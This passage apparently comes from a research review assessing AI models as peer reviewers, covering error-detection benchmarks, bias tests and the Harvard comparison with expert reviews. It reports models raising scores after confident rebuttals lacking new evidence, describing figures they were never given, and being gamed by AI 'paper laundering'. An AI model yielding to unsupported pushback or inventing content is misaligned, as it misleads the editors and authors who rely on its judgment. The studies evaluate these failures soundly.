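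The highest scores come from a study Brian and colleagues posted in October 2026 on clinical trial reports. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that they tested 15 models on two sets of papers. The first set came from an older experiment in which 607 human reviewers had looked at trial reports with planted errors. For the second, the researchers planted the same 14 types of error in reports of randomized trials, choosing ones published in 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

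The models found 53% to 99% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers found about 27%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 96% overall and 99% on the newer papers. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper on average.

The high score on the 2026 papers is good evidence that Opus 5.5 was not simply relying on memory of the older ones. But the 14 types include standard flaws in clinical trials, such as faulty random assignment of patients, and medical researchers have detailed checklists for these problems. Litvak discarded his first set of errors because current models found them too easily. The gap between 39% and 99% reflects both better models and easier errors. These studies can't separate the two, but running Opus 5.5 on FLAWS would help to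 do so.

The human figure is also not quite comparable, because it dates from 2008 and the reviewers did not know that the three papers they read contained planted errors. The comparison is fair only if the models also received an ordinary request for a review, since Liu and Shah found that asking a model specifically to look for errors works much better. Human reviewers do seem to be poor at this task, however. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a test in which reviewers found an average of three of nine serious errors in trial reports, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

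Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews, and an Anthropic model ranked first. The graders worked blind and from a fixed answer key, which limits favoritism. Гоменюк gives no rate of false criticisms, so a score of 99% could come from a short, accurate review or from a very long one with many false criticisms.

### Flaws in unaltered papers

Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used flaws raised by human and AI reviewers instead of planted errors. They collected these flaws from reviews of 600 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, discarded criticisms it judged invalid, merged the rest into one list per paper and labeled each flaw critical or minor. A reviewer's recall is the share of the flaws on that list that the reviewer raised.

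Human reviewers found 31% of critical flaws. Reviewer2, a 2024 research system (not the commercial Reviewer3), found 64%, and the other four AI systems found between 20% and 35%. AI compared much less favorably with humans here than on clinical trials, but these research systems are much older than Opus 5.5.

PRISM measures recall against a list of the real flaws that reviewers raised, so it leaves out any flaw that they all missed. Suppose the sleep paper has ten real problems and its reviewers raise six of them. A reviewer who raised three gets a recall of 50%, despite finding only 30% of the real problems. A reviewer who makes many valid criticisms also lengthens the list, which lowers everyone else's recall. Some of Reviewer2's lead over the human reviewers probably comes from the number of criticisms it makes.

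A clear advantage of the method is that it also counts invalid criticisms. The judge model rejected about 3.6% of Reviewer2's criticisms and 16.2% of those from CycleReviewer, another of the systems. Reviewer2 also had the highest recall, so a system can find more flaws without making more false claims. But the judge is a small model. When 15 experienced researchers repeated its work on 25 papers, they agreed with it about a criticism's validity 78% of the time, so it can't reliably measure a rate as low as 3.6%.

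Loc and colleagues also report that no reviewer, human or AI, invented a critical flaw. This is hard to accept as a general result, because a judge model that accepts a false criticism would count it as a valid critical flaw. The judge model in the *Nature*-family study accepted the false criticism of the air pollution paper.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Applying these results to real submissions assumes that planted errors resemble the mistakes scientists make. Li doubts that they do, and objects that although AI is good at spotting inserted errors, the task has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. Much of a life science review concerns whether the experiments support the conclusion and what else the authors should do, and finding a single altered sentence does not test those judgments.

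A planted error can also leave traces that a natural one would not. In the FLAWS example, Gemini changed the formula but not the results, so the two no longer matched. If the original authors had used the weaker formula, their simulation would have produced lower figures, and the paper would have been consistent. A model that is good at spotting contradictions could therefore do well on planted errors and still miss a mistake that the authors carried through the whole paper. Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones, since scientists make plenty of simple mistakes that would have been too easy for FLAWS.

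Language models write most of the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these models may favor mistakes that other language models notice easily. They checked 40 errors and found that most were genuine, but they did not show that these are the errors experts worry about.

Even if each planted error were realistic, the mix of error types might not be, and overall recall depends on how common each type is. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview caught 85.2% of experimental errors and 47.3% of small mathematical ones. At those rates, it would catch about 78% of errors in a field where 80% are experimental and 20% are small mathematical ones (0.8 × 85.2 + 0.2 × 47.3), and about 55% if the proportions were reversed. Litvak points out that nobody knows the real proportions. He considered estimating them from the errors that AI reviewers find, adjusted for how often they miss each type, but this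 fails for any type they never find.

Researchers could instead use papers with known natural errors, such as those that authors have withdrawn. Xi and colleagues say this is difficult because withdrawal notes often do not say exactly what was wrong and may leave out other errors. One team went through such papers by hand and collected 91 errors from 83 papers, a much smaller set than FLAWS or SPECS.

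So the absolute figures do not transfer to real submissions, and a journal should not expect GPT-5.5 to find 71% of the errors in the papers it receives. Comparisons between systems tested on the same errors are safer to generalize. The staged AAAI-26 system beat a single prompt on all five error types in SPECS, and it is unlikely to lose all of that advantage on natural errors.

### From recall to trust

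An editor reading a review needs to know whether the flaws it mentions exist, which precision measures and recall does not.

An editor also can't treat a paper as flawed just because the AI reviewer commented on it. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on conference papers that were very well or very badly received, judging by citations, awards, review scores and decisions. The weak paper received more comments than the strong one in 83% of the pairs they compared, so the number of comments is some indication of quality. But the strong papers still received an average of 16 comments, compared with 22 for the weak ones.

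Loc and colleagues found no such signal in PRISM. None of the five AI systems raised significantly more of the listed critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, though human reviewers did. The two results are compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues compared papers from the extremes and used newer models. Editors' hard decisions are mostly about papers in the middle.

Ranking the comments would help if the most serious errors came first. In FLAWS, GPT-5 ranked the planted error first in 9.0% of the papers, among its top three in 19.2%, and among its top ten in 39.1%. An editor who read only the top three would have missed just over half of the planted errors in the top ten, even though each undermined one of the paper's main claims. Some of GPT-5's other choices may have been real mistakes in the original papers.

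The closest thing to a check on precision is the public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A judge model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason, classing 109 as false criticisms, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable requests for detail. Another 63 seemed correct, but the user had dismissed them. The 109 false criticisms are about 16% of the comments with votes, close to the share that scientists rejected in the *Nature*-family study. The match may be a coincidence, since users did not vote on 97.5% of the comments and could easily have liked some that were wrong.

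## Four models review 200 articles already published in leading journals

Planted errors test whether an AI reviewer can find flaws, but measuring how often it condemns good work also requires papers without serious flaws. Articles from leading journals are an obvious choice. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) collected 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, each reviewed every article under a blinded protocol.

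Three of the four models recommended major revision or rejection for at least 85% of the 200 articles, and the fourth did so for 17.5%. The overall rate was 75.6% (605 of 800 reviews). The 85% minimum follows from the range of rates for single models, 17.5% to 100%. The models at the two ends account for 35 and 200 of the 605 recommendations, which leaves 370 for the other two, so each of those must have made at least 170.

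Hamroun also planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each article. In the imaginary sleep trial, such a flaw might be counting each student's 30 nights as 30 different students, which would make the result look far more certain than it is. The best model detected 60.5% of the planted flaws and the worst detected 17.0%. Hamroun concludes that the models have low specificity and low sensitivity.

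### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound papers that it passes. If all 200 original articles are sound, and a recommendation of major revision or rejection counts as a flag, the models' combined specificity is 195/800, or 24.4%. It ranges from 0% for the harshest model to 82.5% for the most lenient.

An editor learns nothing from a reviewer who flags every paper (perfect sensitivity) or passes every paper (perfect specificity). The harshest model recommended either major revision or rejection for every article, so however good the articles are, its verdicts are useful only if its choice between the two reflects their quality.

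However, Hamroun's specificity figure depends on the review's overall verdict, while the detection rate depends on whether the review identifies one particular flaw. Judged by its verdicts, a model that recommended major revision for all 200 altered articles would have a sensitivity of 100%, even if it had noticed only 17% of the planted flaws. A better way to measure false alarms is to judge each complaint about an unaltered paper separately, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does.

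### Are the harsh verdicts false alarms?

The 24.4% figure rests on the assumption that published articles are sound, and some are not, as the invented citations in NeurIPS papers showed. Human reviewers also often demand major changes to papers that journals later publish, and they even reject finished articles. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) cites a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Nine went unrecognized, and the journals rejected eight of those.

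The articles in Hamroun's study, however, had already been through review and revision. Reviewers of a first submission may ask for major changes because of problems that the authors then fix. A model's request for major changes to the published version implies that serious problems remain. This must be true of some articles, but it is hard to believe of 85% or more of those in leading journals.

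The models' disagreement is evidence of error, whatever the quality of the articles. The most lenient model passed 165 articles that the harshest one did not, so at least one of the two models was wrong about each of those articles. If only 20 of the 200 articles really needed major revision, the harshest model raised 180 false alarms. If 180 did, the most lenient model missed at least 145. An editor who used only one model would not know which kind of mistake to expect.

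Some older models do raise false alarms. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models read thousands of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the journals. DeepSeek R1 70B's rate ranged from 58% of its clear answers for *Humanities* to 78% for *Molecules*. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible errors, both too complex to settle. The number of reported errors depended much more on the model than on the journal, and the same seems true of Hamroun's figures.

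### Where each model draws the line

The verdict depends heavily on the model version. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favors acceptance. The table shows how often the models gave a 3 or 4.

| Reviewer | Ratings of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
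| Human reviewers | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Eight OpenAI models | 0–29% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. A conference that switched from one to the other would have replaced a reviewer that favored most papers with one that favored few. Chance explains very little of this difference, because when the reviews were repeated, only one paper per version moved between favored and not favored. Even when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 favored 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 still favored 12%.

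The two versions agreed much more closely about which papers were stronger. Guo also had the models estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 further papers, the estimates from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the shares of papers they favored differed by 44 percentage points. Much of the spread in Hamroun's study could likewise come from differences in how strong a paper must be for each model to favor it.

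A harsh model can therefore still provide useful information, but an editor may not see it in the verdict. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while its percentile estimates reached 0.66. Even those estimates missed some differences in quality, with a median of 56.5 for both award-winning papers and ordinary submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol also rated 16 of 20 award-winning papers 1 or 2.

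Guo then tested whether the newer Opus version found more problems or only judged the same ones more strictly. He removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate the criticisms written by the other. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of favorable ratings by 35 percentage points, so the criticisms themselves accounted for much of the change. When GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating, the drop was also 35 points, and 24 points remained after a rewrite that kept the technical content but removed evaluative language.

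Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the text of 30 papers and found that the text contradicted 5% of Opus 5.5's points and 8% of Opus 4.6's. That is roughly 1.4 contradicted points in a typical Opus 5.5 review and 1.0 in an Opus 4.6 review. Opus 5.5 was harsher because it made many more criticisms, most of them with some basis in the paper, and not because it made up a larger share of them.

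Those criticisms could still be too minor to justify a harsh verdict. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues studied repeatedly treated minor problems as serious. If Hamroun's models behaved like Opus 5.5, many of their harsh verdicts were false alarms because the models overestimated how serious the problems were, even where the criticisms were true. But GPT-6.1 Sol's check is weaker evidence than an expert's, since judge models have accepted false criticisms before.

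### Prestige

A review based on a paper's content should give the same score when only the presentation changes. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, 25 from each of the conference's four decision categories, which range from rejected papers to those chosen for talks. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored each paper from 0 to 10, once in its original form and again after a single change. The table shows the average effect of each change on the score.

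| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper described as coming from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Paper described as coming from a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Main claims worded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Main claims worded neutrally | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Main claims worded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident rebuttal without new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

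All of these effects are statistically significant except those of neutral wording. Adding one sentence that described the paper's origin as lesser-known had the largest effect, lowering the scores of 88% of the papers. The penalty affected both accepted and rejected papers.

Alharbi found no such effect. He gave 165 ICLR 2026 papers to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, with the authors' affiliations hidden, replaced by famous universities, or replaced by invented small ones. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral's were just as close together. Affiliation also made no difference to how many planted errors the models detected.

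The two studies may conflict because they presented information about prestige differently. Wang and colleagues put it in the instructions to the model, where it could look like a hint about how to score, while Alharbi put it in the paper, where a reviewer would normally see it. But Alharbi's models were also poorly suited to detecting bias toward famous universities, because they hardly distinguished between papers. Working from the text alone, they gave every group an average score of 7.0 to 7.2, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

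Prestige effects matter most for journals that show reviewers the authors' names. Many conferences hide them. Hamroun's protocol was also blinded, so prestige is unlikely to explain the harsh verdicts in that study.

### Wording

The effect of cautious wording is harder to keep out of a review, since every paper is written with some degree of confidence. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in both a more confident and a less confident style. In the less confident style, the sleep trial's "The app lengthens sleep" might become "The app appears to lengthen sleep". Six models then reviewed the two versions separately. The table gives results for four of the models. A paper counts as accepted if it scores above the researchers' threshold of 4.5 out of 10.

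| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

Some of these changes are random, because a model's score varies from one run to the next. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the confident version of 15.1% of the papers and only the cautious version of 10.1%, a net effect of about 5 percentage points. The net effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 18 points. Sonnet's average scores were 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the cautious ones, on either side of the acceptance threshold, so a modest difference in score changed many decisions. Far fewer would probably have changed with a threshold of 6.

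The effect seems to be mainly a penalty for caution. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions (such as "may" or "appears to") per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. In a follow-up test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models, while removing words that express certainty had a smaller effect. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that cautious wording lowered scores and bold wording did not raise them. However, two of the six models in the newer study scored the confident versions above the originals.

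Part of the penalty may be legitimate, because "appears to lengthen sleep" is a weaker claim than "lengthens sleep". Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed Opus 5 to preserve each claim's scope and evidence, but the cautious versions scored lowest on an automatic measure of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. Removing the hedges and expressions of certainty raised this to 0.935, so the rewriting may have changed more than tone. Still, authors risk a lower score by describing their uncertainty accurately.

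The style of the English mattered much less. Versions with native-like and non-native-like vocabulary and sentence patterns scored about the same, with no statistically significant differences. AI reviewers may be fairer than people in this respect, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same content lower when the English is non-native-like. But AI reviewers may favor AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found this preference in reviewers built on several families of models, and human annotators' judgments did not match it.

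Figures can also raise a score without improving the review. In Alharbi's experiment, adding them raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but both models detected fewer planted errors. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose decisions changed most with the wording, tended to score accepted papers above rejected ones (AUROC 0.71, where chance is 0.5), which suggests that AI reviewers do respond to content. Some of their judgments about content seem more reliable than others. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o's correctness scores for 41 accounting papers predicted which would appear in the field's top three journals within two years, but its scores for originality and significance did not.

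### Rebuttals

Wang and colleagues also replied to each AI review with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.53 points on average, and none fell. The share of articles whose scores rose is given as 81% in the paper's text but 89% in a figure caption. Authors have manipulated AI reviewers in other ways too.

Some of the criticisms the models dropped may have been wrong, so a higher score was not always a mistake. But the rebuttals gave the models no way to tell which criticisms to drop. Asking the models to reconsider without any rebuttal would show how much of the increase came from the authors' confidence and how much from being asked again. The AAAI-26 system avoided this problem because it never revised a review after the authors replied, but this also meant it could not correct a misreading that they had pointed out.

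## The Harvard comparison of AI reviews with paid expert reviews

The strongest published case for AI reviewers is an October 2026 study by King and Worthington, of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science. They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, a higher standard than ordinary journal and conference reviewers, who usually work unpaid and short of time. They conclude that the AI reviews are "better, by every measure we could construct", and make incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

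The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service the institute developed to give academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. Experts in the field choose reviewers from other universities. The reviewers do not see the authors' names, and they know that a good review can bring another paid assignment. Their instructions are to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and help the author revise. They do not have to decide whether a journal should publish the paper. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. The comparison covers all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two reviews,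 for a total of 134.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For the "matched" review, it received the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. For the "tuned" review, it had web search, which it used 12.4 times per paper on average, and a prompt that King and Worthington wrote for this review. They instructed it to look for earlier work the authors had missed, cite only sources it had found online, and begin with the two or three most important problems. They wrote the prompt before any judging and left the judging criteria out of it.

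### GPT-5.5 and three former editors as judges

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews. It first identified from the manuscript which of seven areas, such as methods or figures, applied to the paper, so that a review of a paper without figures could not lose for failing to discuss them. It then compared the human and AI reviews twice, swapping their order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

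GPT-5.5 chose the tuned AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. It saw only the reviews, so it could not check whether a criticism was true. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that King and Worthington repeated the test with the manuscript included. The AI review again won at least 132 pairs, and the human review won none.

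GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews from 0 to 10. The AI reviews averaged 8.7 and the human reviews 6.0, according to *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The AI reviews won every pairwise comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% of comparisons on figures, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication.

The widest gaps were on sources, where the AI scored 9.55 and the humans 4.73, and on figures, where the AI scored 7.57 and the humans 2.95. Both gaps partly reflect what the human reviewers left out, since many did not mention the figures. If one reviewer of the imaginary sleep trial wrote two pages on the 20 missing students and nothing on the graphs, that reviewer would lose on figures to one who briefly covered both. Web search explains much of the result on sources, because without it Claude won only 62% of the pairs in that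 category.

The three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs of reviews, and they chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, points out that the editors did not know an AI had written one review in each pair. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 and in the *Nature*-family study were labeled as such, so the Harvard result is less likely to reflect prejudice for or against AI.

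But 新智元 reports that the editors agreed 80% of the time, which suggests that all three judged the same ten pairs and that the sample is even smaller than it looks. One editor never chose a human review, so if all three did judge the same pairs, 80% agreement means they unanimously preferred the AI review for seven papers and split on three.

The same article emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another. GPT-5.5 never chose a human review, so its rate of agreement with the editors equals the share of their choices that were AI reviews, 26 of 30. A program that always picked the AI review without reading either one would agree with the editors equally often.

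Li objects that the editors could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. The editors had not read the manuscripts at all. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports a related criticism from other researchers, that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects.

Li's objection is convincing as far as accuracy goes. An editor who has not read the sleep trial can't know that a complaint about a missing control group is false, and might prefer the review that contains it. The editors could still tell whether a review was clear, specific and well argued. So their votes are some evidence that people, as well as models, find the AI reviews persuasive, but the votes can't confirm that the AI reviewer was right.

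### Why a judge model may prefer AI reviews

King and Worthington themselves give two reasons to doubt a judge model. Models can give higher scores to text written by other models, and an overall score can be too high for a review that is fluent but generic or poorly grounded in the paper.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, documented the second problem. They had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, all in the versions the human reviewers had seen. GPT-5 then read each paper with one review at a time and scored the review from 1 to 7. The table gives the ICLR results and the reviewers' ratings of the papers on a ten-point scale.

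| Reviewer | Judge's score for the review | Rating of accepted papers | Rating of rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.8 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 8.00 | 8.03 |
| Human reviewers | 3.5 | 5.18 | 3.65 |

GPT-5 gave its own reviews full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness on essentially every paper, which proves little because it was judging its own work. Its score for Qwen is more informative because Qwen comes from another developer. GPT-5 rated Qwen's reviews far above the human ones, although Qwen gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same rating and its comments were slightly more general than the human reviewers'. GPT-5 was not necessarily wrong about Qwen, since a reviewer can write useful comments and still rate every paper 8. But its score did not reflect how poorly Qwen's ratings separated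 accepted papers from rejected ones.

Length also makes AI reviews look better. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. Across the two sets of papers, GPT-5 made a median of 36 criticisms per review, and human reviewers made 11. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. When Fichtl and colleagues reduced each review to the number of criticisms in a typical human review of the same paper, averaging over all possible selections of criticisms, GPT-5's coverage fell to about the human level.

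A judge model may also share the reviewer's blind spots. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had reviewers built on GPT and Claude models assess 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human reviews, averaging 0.882 compared with 0.811 on a measure of similarity in meaning and language where identical texts score 1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

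The effect was weaker outside the experiment. A detector had labeled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 papers as fully AI-generated. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 among these reviews and 0.467 among the rest.

Li cites this work against King and Worthington's use of GPT-5.5 to judge the reviews. Baumann and colleagues tested models as reviewers, not as judges of reviews, so their results don't directly show how GPT-5.5 would judge them. But if GPT-5.5 would have raised many of the same points as Claude, it may rate those points as the important ones and underrate a point that only a human specialist would make. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the Harvard reviews.

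### King and Worthington's tests of the judge

King and Worthington chose a judge from a different developer so that no model would grade its own work. They also ran about ten kinds of checks on the result. The table shows five that 新智元 describes.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviews win by being longer | Keep only the 44 pairs of similar length | AI won all 44 |
| The judge likes AI style | Claude rewrites the human reviews in an AI style, keeping their points | No human review won, and their average rating went from 5.93 to 5.87 |
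| Some human reviews were weak | From the top 40% of human reviews, keep the 28 closest to the AI in rating | No human review won |
| Claude remembers the published papers | Compare ratings of matched reviews of papers from 2022 or earlier with those from 2025–26 | 8.2 and 8.1 |
| The result depends on one judge | Claude and GPT swap roles over 416 comparisons | AI won more than 90% with either judge |

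These tests make it unlikely that length or style explains the AI's lead in the ratings. On style, the human reviews gained nothing when they sounded like Claude. The matched reviews also scored above 8, so most of the AI's lead did not depend on web search or the special prompt.

None of the five tests rules out the possibility that AI judges favor AI reviews because they value the same points. Rewriting a human review changes its wording but keeps its points, which both Claude and GPT may undervalue. Swapping the two models wouldn't reveal this bias if they have the same preferences. GPT-5 gave Qwen high scores, so a judge from another developer can still strongly favor AI reviews.

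Erz finds a win rate of almost 100% suspicious because effects in social science are rarely so clean. He also relays the criticism that a language model chose the areas of comparison, and that King and Worthington did not measure whether people would have chosen the same ones. Giving figures and sources the same weight as theory favors a reviewer that comments on everything. But rapidPeer had asked its human reviewers to be comprehensive too, so it was fair to count omissions against them. The AI reviews were probably more thorough, but it is much less certain that their most important criticism was better than the expert's, which may matter more to an author.

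### Checking claims against the manuscripts

King and Worthington's accuracy check avoids many of these problems because it doesn't involve judging which review is better. They split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into separate claims about the paper and removed any sign of who had written them. A language model then compared each claim with the manuscript and marked it wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, such as when a reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks but Section 5 reported some.

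| | AI (matched) | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Claim assessments | 1,039 | 956 |
| Marked wrong | 57 (5.5%) | 152 (15.9%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 37.1% | 64.2% |

That is an average of about 0.4 wrong claims per AI review and 1.1 per human review. Each AI review had slightly more claims to check, so the AI's lower rate was not a result of saying less. The 1,039 assessments cover 959 distinct claims, probably because the AI reviews of the ten papers with two human reviews were counted twice.

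People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three cases, the model had wrongly marked a claim by Claude as false, so this sample shows no bias in Claude's favor. King and Worthington also inserted 258 false sentences into reviews, making each one by changing a few words of a true sentence to reverse its meaning. The model flagged all 258 false sentences and none of 258 true ones.

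However, a reversed sentence is easy to detect. GPT-5.5 did far worse on the genuine errors in Song and colleagues' tests, so its perfect score on inserted errors is weak evidence that it catches subtle misreadings. It must have missed some errors in both kinds of review, but this would undermine the comparison only if it missed far more in the AI reviews. For the AI's error rate to reach 15.9%, another 108 of its claims would have to be false, with no additional errors in the human reviews. GPT-5.5 could have missed some errors because it shares weaknesses with the AI reviewer, but probably not that many.

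The definition of a wrong claim is also narrow, covering only claims that the manuscript contradicts. If a reviewer of the sleep paper made up the claim that most people abandon such apps within a week, it would not count as an error, because nothing in the manuscript contradicts it. Claims that the model couldn't verify stayed in the total without counting as errors, which lowers both rates. The share of unsupported claims could therefore be higher than the 5.5% that were contradicted.

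The AI figure of 5.5% is close to the result in the *Nature*-family study, where an estimated 5% to 7% of AI criticisms misstated the paper. However, Opus 4.8 is newer than any model the scientists graded in that study.

The error rates for human reviews are harder to reconcile. Experts found factual errors in 4.6% of human comments on NLP papers, less than a third of the Harvard rate. rapidPeer's longer reviews may describe the paper in more detail, which leaves more room for error. A model that checks every sentence may also notice errors that a human checker would overlook. The human reviewers could also consult supplementary files, which might support a claim that the manuscript alone seems to contradict. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.8 misstates papers less often than the paid experts did, but the threefold difference may not hold elsewhere.

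Even a perfectly accurate check of this kind would not detect when a reviewer misjudges how serious a problem is, which was the *Nature*-family scientists' main complaint about AI reviewers. Neither GPT-5.5 nor editors who did not have the manuscripts were well placed to notice these misjudgments.

### Citations

The tuned reviews cited 651 works with a DOI or arXiv number, the standard identifiers for papers. King and Worthington looked up every one in databases and found that all of them existed, so the true rate of fabrication is probably below 0.5%. They also checked whether a sample of the cited works fitted the points Claude had used them to make. Of the 100 cases they could judge, 99 fitted. The Harvard check is better evidence that an author can rely on the references than the one at AAAI-26, which covered only whether a source existed.

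King and Worthington checked claims about the manuscripts in the matched AI reviews and found a 5.5% error rate. They checked citations in a different set, the tuned reviews, and found the references clean. The citation result applies only to reviews written with web search and a prompt that forbade citing from memory.

### Whether the papers improved

King and Worthington did not track how authors used the reviews, so they can't say whether an AI review leads to a better paper than an expert's does. They also did not study publication decisions, which rapidPeer reviewers do not make, or how a switch to AI reviewing would affect research as a whole. They do discuss the risk that such a switch would narrow the range of views in research and give a few AI companies more influence over the field.

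King and Worthington say more evidence is needed before extending the results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. The papers include some purely qualitative work, but critics whom Erz cites say almost all of them are quantitative. Two journal comparisons from 2026, one in general medicine and one in cardiology, had opposing results. King and Worthington also disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, though their findings do little to promote a service that sells human reviews.

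The question of whether papers improve is important to one of their proposals. As Turner describes it, journals would publish an official review prompt, and authors would use it to get AI reviews and revise their paper before submitting. They would send in the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements, and the editor would read both alongside a second AI review generated with a private prompt.

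Baumann and colleagues tested a cruder version of such revision, which they call paper laundering. They gave a model a paper's source file and its AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without new experiments or human oversight. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average on a ten-point scale. The process cost about $0.25 per paper. Most changes were stylistic, adding both hedges and emphatic words such as "robust". The more substantial additions were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support.

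An author who revised carefully could do much better than this. But the rewrites raised scores from both GPT and Claude reviewers, so a private second prompt might not reveal that a paper had only been polished.

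## Journal studies in which editors and authors judge the reviews

The Harvard comparison used human reviews by well-paid experts. Three other studies published in 2026 used ordinary reviews of medical and life-science manuscripts, and their results conflict. In one, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reports on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* with the human reviewers' reports. According to King and Worthington, the human reports raised more detailed and varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

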